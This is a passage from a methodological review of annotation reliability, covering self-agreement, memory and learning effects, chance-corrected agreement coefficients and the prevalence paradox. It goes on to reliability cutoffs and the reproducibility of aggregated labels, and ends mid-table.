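In the experiment, 40 per cent of items fell in the straightforward cell, 36.5 per cent in the ambiguous cell, 14.5 per cent in the subjective cell and 9 per cent in the last one. To check whether the cells' names fitted the items in them, two postdoctoral researchers in language technology marked each item as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, and resolved disagreements with a third researcher. If the matrix worked, the items they marked subjective would have had higher self-agreement than those they marked ambiguous. The three groups did not differ significantly in either kind of agreement (*p* = 0.26),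 and Abercrombie and colleagues say they failed to validate the theory.

The test was too weak to show that the matrix is wrong. The two experts had limited agreement on which items were subjective, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Noise in their judgements would hide a real relationship, just as it weakens a correlation. Each item's self-agreement figure is also noisy because it is based on only 16 pairs of labels. If every annotator had the same 74 per cent chance of repeating a label on every item, random variation alone would give these figures a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with the observed 16. The researchers had also picked only high-disagreement items, which left fewer clear cases.

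The matrix also has a deeper problem that a larger experiment would not solve. An annotator who misreads the instructions the same way each time will agree with their earlier labels and disagree with everyone else, so the mistake will look like a perspective. Conversely, a person may have mixed feelings about a joke and give a different answer each week, even though the joke's meaning is clear. High self-agreement means that a label is stable, but finding out why requires other evidence, such as annotators' explanations of their choices.

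### Images, sentiment and subjectivity

Other kinds of labels show similar inconsistency. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, used still images from online videos of events such as weddings and birthday parties. Annotators rated, from 0 to 100 per cent, their confidence that an image came from a video of a named event. Five months later, five of them rated 60 of their images again. Their new ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different annotators.

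The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much of that gap is noise. If 0.788 is the reliability of one person's ratings, the long-run averages of two annotators would correlate at about 0.673/0.788, or 0.85. So the annotators differed in how they judged the images, but less than their single ratings suggest. The estimate depends on only five people, whom Sanders and colleagues invited because they had labelled the most images.

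Ratings of single words change as well. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowdworkers to rate terms on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and showed them 180 of the terms twice. The workers changed 37 per cent of their ratings, and the changed ratings moved by an average of 1.27 points. Nine options leave more room for small changes than two or three, so this rate is not comparable with the 26 per cent in the four language tasks. But for 12 of the 90 repeated phrases, the average change was 2 points or more.

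In a study of Estonian texts, two annotators agreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores, which seems to contradict the idea that agreement between annotators sets a lower limit on self-agreement. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three annotators score 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated with their own old scores at 0.579 and 0.419, but with each other at 0.678.

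The choice of texts probably explains most of this. Gailit and colleagues selected 220 of the 250 because one annotator's first score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Many of those first scores would have been far from what the same person would normally give, so a second score was likely to be closer to that person's norm. That lowers the correlation between the rounds without affecting the correlation between two people in the second round. The 0.678 is close to the 0.627 that the same two annotators reached on all 1,000 texts the first time. Abercrombie and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting items based on disagreements among earlier annotators, who did not take part in the experiment.

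### Memory

Annotators who remember their earlier answers can appear much more consistent than they are. If an annotator has a 0.8 probability of calling each of a set of comments toxic, 32 per cent of the labels would change on average in a second, independent round. If the annotator remembers and repeats half of the earlier answers, only 16 per cent would change.

Some of this effect is probably present in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of similarity ratings. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately in meaning and form. Each person saw three pairs a second time in the same round. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Their second rating was always within one point of their first,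 whereas different annotators came within one point of each other in only 78 to 84 per cent of comparisons.

Qiu and colleagues placed at least 12 other items between the two showings and swapped the order of the answers. These steps reduce the influence of memory but probably do not eliminate it. With only 24 repeats, three more or fewer matches would change the match rate by 12.5 percentage points.

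Annotators can recognise an item without remembering the label they gave it. After four months, the Estonian annotators recognised some texts, including a news story about a house fire, but said they did not remember where they had placed them on the scale. A position on a scale of 0 to 100 is presumably harder to remember than a "yes" or a "no", so tasks with few options may need longer gaps between the two rounds of labelling.

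Researchers in medical imaging have paid more attention to memory, because they often compare two types of equipment by asking doctors to read the same scans twice. They call the gap between readings a washout period. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* recommends showing the images in a new random order each time and treats seven weeks as an adequate gap. *Validation of digital microscopy* reports washout periods from a few days to many months in studies where pathologists read the same cases on glass slides and on a screen.

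Conditions can differ between two readings even when a washout period separates them. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of lighting, four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding in the same scans twice, more than six months apart. They read in bright light the first time and in a dim reading room the second time. Any change in a doctor's answer could come from the lighting or from the ordinary inconsistency of a repeated reading. Separating the two would require another group that read twice in the same light.

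### Learning and changes of mind

Memory makes annotators look more consistent, but practice can make them look less so. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

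The annotators assigned almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds, 1,821 and 1,816, but on average they kept only 65 per cent of each technique's labels. Comparing the totals would have missed nearly all of the change. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.442 for their agreement with themselves and about 0.32 for their agreement with each other. They kept 74.5 per cent of their "flattery" labels but only 40.8 per cent of those for "liking", a vaguer category that they often replaced with a more specific one.

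Markiewicz and colleagues argue that some of these changes were improvements, and note that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. The annotators worked faster and felt more confident in the second round. A language model given 30 examples from the second round also matched the labels on the other dialogues slightly better than one given examples from the first, scoring 0.536 compared with 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match.

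This is weak evidence that the later labels were more accurate. The same annotators had labelled the test dialogues, after the first round and after a session in which the researchers answered their questions. The second-round labels may have matched the test labels better because the annotators had settled into the same habits by then, whether or not those habits were right. Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. The experts showed the clearest signs of improvement, and they changed fewer of their labels than the non-experts.

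Standards can also shift within a single batch of work. One of the Estonian annotators said that after several subjective texts in a row, they started looking for signs of objectivity, and suspected that this had lowered the scores of the texts that came next. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms in abdominal Computed Tomography*, radiologists grading scan quality grew to dislike images from one processing method as the reviews went on. The study found no sign that they got used to the method over weeks or months.

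If an annotator's standards change between rounds, their labels will differ more often than noise alone would produce, as they would if two different people had labelled the items. Two rounds of labels cannot show how much of the inconsistency comes from such a change. The annotator may also remember and repeat some earlier labels, which would hide some of the noise.

### Longer gaps

Annotators become less consistent with their own earlier labels as the time between labellings grows. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010), annotators linked the words of Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations. Their agreement with their own earlier links was 98.15 per cent after one week, 97.07 per cent after two weeks and 94.51 per cent after a month, so the share of mismatches roughly tripled. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that ratings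 became more inconsistent as the gap grew from minutes to days.

Either fading memory or changing standards would produce this pattern. If memory were the only cause, consistency should stop falling once annotators had forgotten their answers, and the level at which it settled would be the best estimate of their real repeatability. In the figures from Li and colleagues, agreement fell by about one point a week over the month, with no sign of levelling off. But those figures are only three measurements from a pilot project, and nobody appears to have followed the same annotators and items long enough to find out where the decline ends.

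The type of task seems to matter more than the time between labellings. Annotators doing word alignment, which has detailed rules, repeated about 95 per cent of their links after a month, while annotators of the four language tasks repeated only 74 per cent of their labels after two weeks. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a difference in self-agreement between two datasets to the length of the gap.

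Abercrombie and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly because of these earlier results, but *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists the length of the gap among the questions on which researchers have no agreed practice. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not give enough information to work out how long the gap was, and most of the others repeated the items within the same session, when memory is strongest. Self-agreement measured within a single session is best treated as an upper limit on how consistent the annotators would be if they had forgotten their answers.

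### Consistent but wrong

Relabelling cannot show that a stable label is correct. An annotator who believes that all sarcasm is offensive will make the same mistake every time.

This matters when dataset builders use self-agreement to decide whom to trust. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes software that weights each annotator by their agreement with themselves and with others. On one dataset, using these weights to combine the labels and train a model raised the model's score from 0.691 to 0.740, where 1 is perfect. Giving less weight to people who answer at random is sensible, but a weight based on self-agreement alone would also favour the annotator with the fixed idea about sarcasm. Adding agreement with others corrects for this only if the others do not share the idea. Self-agreement has the same limitation when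 researchers use it to correct a model's score for noise in the labels.

To check whether labels are correct, researchers need some items with known answers. Qiu and colleagues included pairs in which the two chatbot answers were identical, so the only right rating was 5 out of 5. The annotators gave that rating in 46 of 48 cases. But such items are usually easy, and most of the pairs in the study had no known answer. Someone who rated every pair 5 would have scored perfectly on both this check and the repeat check.

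## Different annotators on the same items

*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) recommends comparing different people's labels because this avoids the problem of memory. But the annotator is then no longer held fixed, so any lasting difference between the people, such as a stricter reading of the instructions, counts as error.

In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff ranks agreement between people as stronger evidence about labels than one person's consistency. He ranks agreement with a trusted standard as stronger still, but such standards rarely exist.

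Artstein says that annotators in a reliability test should follow written guidelines, work independently and come from a well-defined population, and that the test items should resemble the rest of the data. If two annotators discuss the hard cases, their errors are no longer independent, and their agreement overstates how well the written guidelines would work for anyone else.

### Two annotators and one small table

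Percentage agreement is the share of items to which both annotators give the same label. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians read 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and call each one normal or abnormal. Two of them, A and C, produce these counts:

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
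| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

A and C agree on 17 of the 20 recordings, or 85 per cent, but they would sometimes agree by chance. A labels 30 per cent of the recordings "abnormal" and C labels 45 per cent. If both labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 and both say "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so they would agree 52 per cent of the time.

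Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A and C disagree on 15 per cent of the items, which is 0.31 times the 48 per cent expected by chance. Kappa is one minus that ratio, or 0.69. A negative kappa means that the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

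Artstein illustrates the need for a correction with a task in which annotators look for places where a biology text renames a gene. Only about 200 of the text's 19,000 words qualify. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would agree on 98 per cent of the text, but their kappa would be −0.01.

### More annotators and other kinds of label

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any number of annotators. For each item it takes the share of pairs of annotators who agree, then averages over items. It also calculates chance agreement differently, by pooling everyone's labels into one set of rates. A and C together say "abnormal" in 15 of 40 labels, or 37.5 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.375² + 0.625² = 0.53 and the coefficient is 0.68. Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa generalizes Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. Artstein therefore asks researchers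 who report a "kappa" to say which one they used.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement.

For plain categories, alpha differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a correction for small samples. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* gives the difference as (1 − kappa)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of labels. For A and C that is 0.32/40, or 0.008. More importantly, alpha can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha can also be computed when labels are missing. For these reasons, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed it as the standard measure in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*.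 Weighted kappa also penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, but it works only for two annotators.

The intraclass correlation is the usual choice for numerical ratings. It estimates the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. This share is the reliability coefficient of classical test theory. The intraclass correlation can be applied to A and C by coding "abnormal" as 1 and "normal" as 0.

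| Measure | Annotators | Labels | Correction for chance | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Categories | None | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories | Each annotator's own rates | 0.69 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Any number, equal for every item | Categories | Pooled rates | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, gaps allowed | Categories, ranks or numbers | Pooled rates, adjusted for sample size | 0.69 |
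| Intraclass correlation | Any number | Numbers | Compares variances instead | 0.69 |

The choice of coefficient matters much less here than the number of items. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.38 to 1.00 for Cohen's kappa. They also calculate that a study would need 121 recordings with five obstetricians, or 95 with eight, to estimate an agreement of about 80 per cent to within five percentage points.

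### Kappa as a share of variance

The intraclass correlation comes out so close to the kappas because both estimate a ratio of variances. Cohen and Fleiss defined their coefficients as calculations on a table of labels. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, showed this for kappa by asking what such a calculation estimates in a whole population.

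Suppose annotators are interchangeable, so each label comes from a random member of a large pool. Let *p*(*i*) be the probability that item *i* receives a "yes", and let *m* be the average of *p*(*i*) over all items. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, *p*(*i*) is the item's true score, and the error variance of one label is *p*(*i*)[1 − *p*(*i*)].

Two independent labels for an item disagree with a probability of twice that variance, so the observed disagreement across all items is twice the average error variance. To find the disagreement expected by chance, imagine comparing labels from two unrelated items. Each is "yes" with probability *m*, so they disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is twice the total variance of the labels. The twos cancel:

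kappa = 1 − (error variance)/(total variance)

Since the total variance is Var(*p*) plus the error variance, this becomes

kappa = Var(*p*)/[*m*(1 − *m*)],

the true-score share of the variance. The result applies to kappa with pooled rates, and a sample will give a value somewhere near it. Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979), in *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets*, showed that the sample kappa matches the intraclass correlation except for terms that vanish as the number of items grows. Some researchers skip the table altogether. *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN Checklist*, a study of a checklist for judging medical articles, calculates kappa directly from the variance between articles and the error variance.

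For example, suppose half the items have a 0.9 probability of a "yes" and the other half have a 0.1 probability. Two annotators agree on any item with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The mean probability is 0.5 and every item is 0.4 away from it, so Var(*p*) is 0.16. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so kappa is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the items are at 0.9 and the other 95 per cent are at 0.1. Two annotators still agree on 82 per cent of items, and the error variance is still 0.09. But the mean falls to 0.14, Var(*p*) to 0.0304 and the total variance to 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204, so kappa is only 0.25. Removing the best and worst answers lowered the reliability of the chatbot ratings in the same way, by reducing the variance between items. This effect probably also contributed to the kappa of 0.04 between annotators in the four language tasks, since the researchers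 had chosen items that divide people.

Kraemer gives kappa a second meaning that is easier to picture. It is the probability that a new annotator labels an item "yes" if its first label was "yes", minus the probability if its first label was "no". In the balanced set these probabilities are 82 and 18 per cent, so kappa is 0.64. In the other set they are 36 and 10 per cent, so one annotator's "yes" predicts the next annotator's label much less well.

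Forcing a graded quality into two categories also lowers kappa. In Kraemer's example, a clinic turns a numerical measurement with a reliability of 0.70 into a yes-or-no diagnosis. Kappa is then 0.49 even with the cutoff at the median, where the loss is smallest. It drops because a "yes" doesn't distinguish a patient just above the cutoff from one far above it, even though the observers are no worse.

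### The dispute over rare labels

Many researchers regard a kappa of 0.25 with 82 per cent agreement as a defect in the coefficient. In 1990 the physician Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case with high agreement but a negative kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* modelled two equally accurate raters and found that the problem becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60 per cent of cases.

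The statistician Kilem Gwet argues that kappa overstates chance agreement because its formula treats every label as if it were assigned at random, whereas annotators presumably guess only when they are unsure. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) explains the reasoning behind Gwet's alternative, AC1. Two annotators who guess between two labels agree half the time. Gwet estimates how often they guess by dividing the variance of the labels, *m*(1 − *m*), by its maximum of 1/4, where *m* is the proportion of labels in one category. Multiplying this estimate by one half gives a chance agreement of 2*m*(1 − *m*), which never exceeds 0.5. Kappa with pooled rates uses 1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*), which approaches 1 as a label becomes rare.

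The two formulas can give quite different values for the same ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000.

Krippendorff denies that there is a paradox. In his view, data are reliable if researchers can rely on them to study differences between items, and data with almost no variation provide little evidence of that. If annotators label 98 per cent of comments "not toxic", their agreement on those comments does not show that they can recognise a toxic one. He has also proposed measures of how much information a set of labels contains about its own reliability, which he compares to the power of a statistical test.

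Feng and Zhao reply that the paradox persists in data that pass Krippendorff's test of adequate information. They also cite an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the task became harder. If chance agreement represents guessing, it should rise, because people guess more on hard tasks.

That is a good objection to the name "chance agreement", but a weaker one to the coefficient. In Kraemer's derivation, the term measures only how much labels vary overall, so the ratio of variances is valid whether or not the annotators guessed. AC1 can't be interpreted as a ratio of variances. In the examples above, it rises from 0.64 to 0.76 when positive items become rare, although the annotators make the same number of errors. It would be 0.98 for the two annotators who never marked the same gene renaming.

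Gwet's supporters are right that a low kappa does not prove that annotators are careless. Kraemer describes a diagnosis that is correct for 95 per cent of patients with a disease and 95 per cent of those without it. If 5 per cent of patients have the disease, kappa is 0.448. She doubts that many medical procedures are more accurate, so 0.448 may be close to the highest kappa achievable for that population.

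Much of the dispute arises because people use "reliability" to mean different things. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines it as true agreement between raters with chance agreement removed, which makes it a property of the raters, whereas the classical coefficient also depends on the items. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* points out that clinicians want to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis. Percentage agreement measures this, while kappa is more useful for telling patients apart.

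Kappa is not necessarily low when one kind of item is rare. The table includes a third set of items, in which annotators seldom answer "yes" by mistake to the common kind. Positive agreement is the probability that a second annotator also answers "yes" to an item when the first has done so.

| Items at 0.9 | Probability of "yes" for the rest | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
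| 50% | 0.10 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 97% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In the middle row, most of the "yes" labels are on items that 90 per cent of annotators would reject. A developer who collected those items to train a toxicity filter would have a problem that AC1 would not reveal. Cutting the stray labels from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises kappa to 0.73, even though positive items are still just as rare.

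Positive agreement is therefore useful alongside kappa when a label is rare, because it shows directly how far to trust a "yes". Other researchers report several chance-corrected coefficients and let readers choose. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) compares a model's choice of scientific papers with a human's and reports kappa, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha still dominate, but complaints about them have grown since 2013.

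### Different habits and missing labels

Kraemer's result assumes that annotators are interchangeable, but real annotators have different labelling tendencies. In the example with five obstetricians, four call between 6 and 9 of the 20 recordings abnormal, and the fifth, E, calls 12 abnormal. Average agreement over all pairs is 73 per cent, and kappa, which allows for each person's own rate of abnormal calls, is 0.45. Without E, agreement is 88 per cent and kappa is 0.75. Most of the disagreement therefore involves E, but a reader given only the kappa of 0.45 would think that all five were fairly inconsistent.

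Cohen's kappa can also rise when annotators use labels at different rates, which is Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. They both say "yes" to 50 and "no" to 20, and they disagree on 30. If the disagreements split evenly, 15 each way, Cohen's kappa is 0.34. If one annotator says "yes" to all 30 and the other says "no", it rises to 0.40, even though the annotators now differ consistently in their standards. Fleiss's kappa is 0.34 in both cases because it pools the annotators' label rates. Artstein prefers pooled rates because the reliability of a procedure should not depend on which annotators happened to carry it out.

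Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even for two annotators with complete labels. In the example, alpha stays at 0.34 when Cohen's kappa is 0.40. The two are close only when annotators use the labels at similar rates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures for language researchers, describes them as equivalent in the two-annotator case, which is not generally true.

For numerical ratings, researchers have to decide whether an annotator's habit of rating high or low counts as error. Suppose one annotator always rates items exactly one point higher than another, and the items' scores have a variance of 4. The "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation is 1, because it ignores the constant difference between annotators. The "absolute agreement" version is 0.89, because it includes that difference in the total variance. The consistency version suits a study that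 only ranks items, provided the same people rate all of them. If some items go to the lenient annotator and others to the strict one, the difference will affect the ranking.

In large datasets, a different handful of people often labels each item. Cohen's kappa doesn't work for this design, and the usual form of Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha uses whatever pairs of labels exist. However, Vanbelle and colleagues note that when the raters change from item to item, researchers can no longer account for each rater's habits and have to assume that the raters are interchangeable.

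Missing labels can also bias alpha if the gaps are not random. If annotators skip the comments they find confusing, the remaining pairs of labels come mostly from easy comments, and alpha will probably be too high for the whole dataset.

### Boxes and text spans

All these coefficients need a fixed list of items, but annotators who draw boxes around the objects in a photograph must first decide what the items are. One may draw a single box around a row of parked bicycles while another draws six.

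*KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) proposes a general method for this problem. The method first matches boxes from different annotators that seem to mark the same object, based on the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It then makes a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each matched object, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the categories in the table. If an annotator was assigned to the image but drew no box for an object, the table records "no object", which counts as a disagreement with those who did draw one. An entry counts as missing data only if the annotator was never asked to look for that object.

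The result depends on how much overlap counts as a match. A strict rule counts two loosely drawn boxes around one object as two objects, each missed by one annotator, which lowers alpha. To avoid an arbitrary choice, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst compare distances between boxes that different annotators drew on the same image with distances between boxes from different images, where any overlap is a coincidence. They set the cutoff at the distance that is equally likely in both groups. The approach extends to outlines and body poses with a different measure of distance, although they tested it mainly on boxes.

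No dataset contains the correct agreement score, so the method was tested on artificial annotations with known errors, modelled on the mistakes in real datasets. The score fell steadily as more errors were added. A simple rule that pairs boxes in order of closeness recovered more of the true matches than a more elaborate one that optimizes all the matches together.

The link with classical reliability is much weaker for boxes, because an object enters the table only if at least one person marks it. Suppose two annotators box cars, and 80 cars have a box from both and 20 from only one. The table contains 180 "car" labels and 20 "no object" labels. The annotators disagree on 20 per cent of the objects, while the expected disagreement is about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, so alpha is −0.11. The table omits the parts of the image where both annotators saw nothing, and including that agreement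 would have raised alpha. The problem is smaller for images with many categories, because matched boxes then also show that annotators can tell the categories apart.

In another experiment, the average score rose as the number of annotators grew from 2 to 18, even though the amount of error was held constant. Most of the gain came with the first six to eight annotators. The reliability of a single annotator's labels should not depend on how many other people took part. The rise may be partly due to stray boxes, because with six annotators, a stray box from one of them adds a column on which the other five agree. Scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators are therefore not directly comparable.

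Text spans, such as the names of people in a news article, raise the same difficulty. According to James, a common solution is the F1 score, computed by treating one annotator's spans as predictions and the other's as the correct answers. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that F1 equals positive agreement. It can be computed without the number of spans that both annotators could have marked but didn't, which nobody knows. Kappa with pooled rates equals positive agreement plus negative agreement minus one, so it is almost equal to F1 when nearly all the text is unmarked and negative agreement is close to 1.

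F1 on exact matches gives no credit for partial overlap. If one annotator marks "President Lincoln" and the other marks "Lincoln", the score is the same as if they had marked different people. The gamma measure aligns the spans first, accounts for their positions and categories, and corrects for chance. Krippendorff's *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* also extends alpha to annotators who choose their own units within a text.

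### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

The best-known reliability cutoffs come from content analysis, in which researchers count themes in material such as newspapers and speeches. In his 1980 textbook, Krippendorff accepted variables with a reliability above 0.80 and allowed only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Jean Carletta recommended the same standard to computational linguists in 1996. Artstein reports that they have largely settled on it, and he finds it reasonable as a rough guide.

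These figures made some sense for their original purpose. Content analysts often looked for correlations between two variables, and noise weakens those correlations. If both variables have a reliability of 0.67, a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to 0.34 under the attenuation formula. But Reidsma and Carletta (2008) point out that computational linguists use labels to train and test programs. The attenuation formula does not show how much a given kappa will harm a program.

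In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed another set of cutoffs, calling kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a later version with some names changed, and warns that both are only a guide. Researchers have since applied the labels to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* objects to using them for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst use similar cutoffs for bounding boxes, where the score also depends on the rule for matching boxes.

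A fixed cutoff doesn't account for the mix of items. The annotators in the examples above had the same error variance throughout, but values of 0.64 and 0.25 suggest that they worked more carefully in one case than in the other. A dataset can also pass because it contains two very different kinds of item. Artstein describes a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall. It was 0.794 for replies that attempted to answer the question, but 0.097 for the other half, in which the character dodged the question. The annotators could tell that evasive replies were less coherent than direct ones, but they could hardly tell which evasive replies were more coherent than others.

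Sampling error makes a pass or fail even less informative. Obstetricians A and C had a kappa of 0.69, which would pass a cutoff of 0.67, but the confidence interval extends down to 0.38. Labels can also pass any cutoff and still be wrong, since annotators can make the same mistake.

One advantage of cutoffs is that a dataset builder who sets a target before collecting labels can't explain away a disappointing result afterwards. But the target should come from the intended use. James reports a proposal to replace universal cutoffs for complex or subjective tasks with benchmarks from repeated labelling. For studies that test whether two yes-or-no variables are related, Kraemer calculates the number of items needed by dividing the number needed with perfect labels by the product of the two kappas. If both kappas are 0.80, the study needs about 1.6 times as many items as with perfect labels.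 The multiple rises to 2.2 if both are 0.67 and to 16 if both are 0.25.

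## Repeating the labelling of a whole dataset

Agreement between annotators measures the reliability of single labels, but dataset builders usually collect several labels for each item and publish an aggregate, such as the average or majority vote. Aggregated labels are usually more reliable than single ones. To find out how much more, researchers can have a new group of annotators label the whole dataset again and compare the two sets of aggregated labels.

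### From one rater to *k* raters

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, define the reliability of an aggregated label as the chance-corrected agreement between repetitions of the aggregate. The calculation is the same as for individual annotators, except that it uses the average or majority vote of *k* ratings in place of each single rating. They object that language researchers still report agreement between individuals even when a dataset's users all rely only on the aggregate.

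Wong and Paritosh's test case was WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity about twenty years earlier. They had crowdworkers rate all the pairs again, twice, with the original guidelines and 13 ratings per pair each time. Across the two repetitions, reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.946 for the averages, based on the reliability of single ratings.

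A full repetition is expensive, so they also tried two substitutes. The first randomly resamples the 13 existing ratings of each pair and treats each resample as a repetition, which gave 0.943. The second applies the Spearman-Brown formula to only two ratings per pair, and its predictions closely matched the measured values up to 13 ratings. But both reuse answers from one group, so they cannot show how another group would have answered.

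### What a majority vote does

Wong and Paritosh knew of no formula that gives the reliability of a majority vote from the reliability of a single label. But the calculation is easy if we know the probability that each item receives a "yes". Suppose again that half the items have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so that a single label has a reliability of 0.64. The mean of three labels has a reliability of 0.84. A majority of three is "yes" with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 for the first half and 0.028 for the second. Both differ from the average of 0.5 by 0.472, so the variance between items is 0.472², or 0.223. The total variance is 0.25, so the reliability of the majority vote is 0.223/0.25 = 0.89.

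The majority vote does better than the mean here because it turns a split of two to one into the same label as a unanimous vote. It does not always do better:

| Probability of "yes" in each half | One label | Mean of 3 | Majority of 3 | Mean of 101 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
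| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every label is a coin toss, so the items do not differ and the reliability is zero however many votes each item gets.

For every item in the third row, most annotators would say "no". A majority of many votes is therefore almost always "no", and the few exceptions are due to chance. Two repetitions with 101 votes per item would agree on about 98 per cent of the items, but their reliability would be close to zero. The mean vote still separates the items at 0.4 from those at 0.1, which is a good reason to publish the share of "yes" votes along with the majority.

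The third row also shows why a formula cannot calculate the reliability of a majority label from single-label reliability alone. Items at 0.67 and 0.33 give a single label the same reliability of 0.12, but the majority of three labels has a reliability of 0.24 instead of 0.17.

### Five new votes on items from nine test sets

In 2022 Ka Wong, Praveen Paritosh and Kurt Bollacker measured the reliability of real majority votes in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* The votes came from a 2021 search by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues for label errors in widely cited test sets. A program picked out items whose published label looked wrong. Five Mechanical Turk workers then saw each item with its published label and the program's suggested label, and chose one, both or neither. The published label counted as correct if at least three of the five chose it alone.

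The replication team gave each item from nine of the test sets to five new workers, with the same selection rules and pay, and compared the new majority verdicts with the old ones. The team left out a tenth set, of audio clips, for technical reasons. The last column of the table comes from a pilot with better-qualified workers.

| Test set | Items | Reliability of one vote, first round | Verdicts that matched (%) | Reliability of the majority | Same, better-qualified workers |
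|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (text) | 93 | −0.01 | 76.3 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Amazon (text) | 1,000 | 0.03 | 64.8 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
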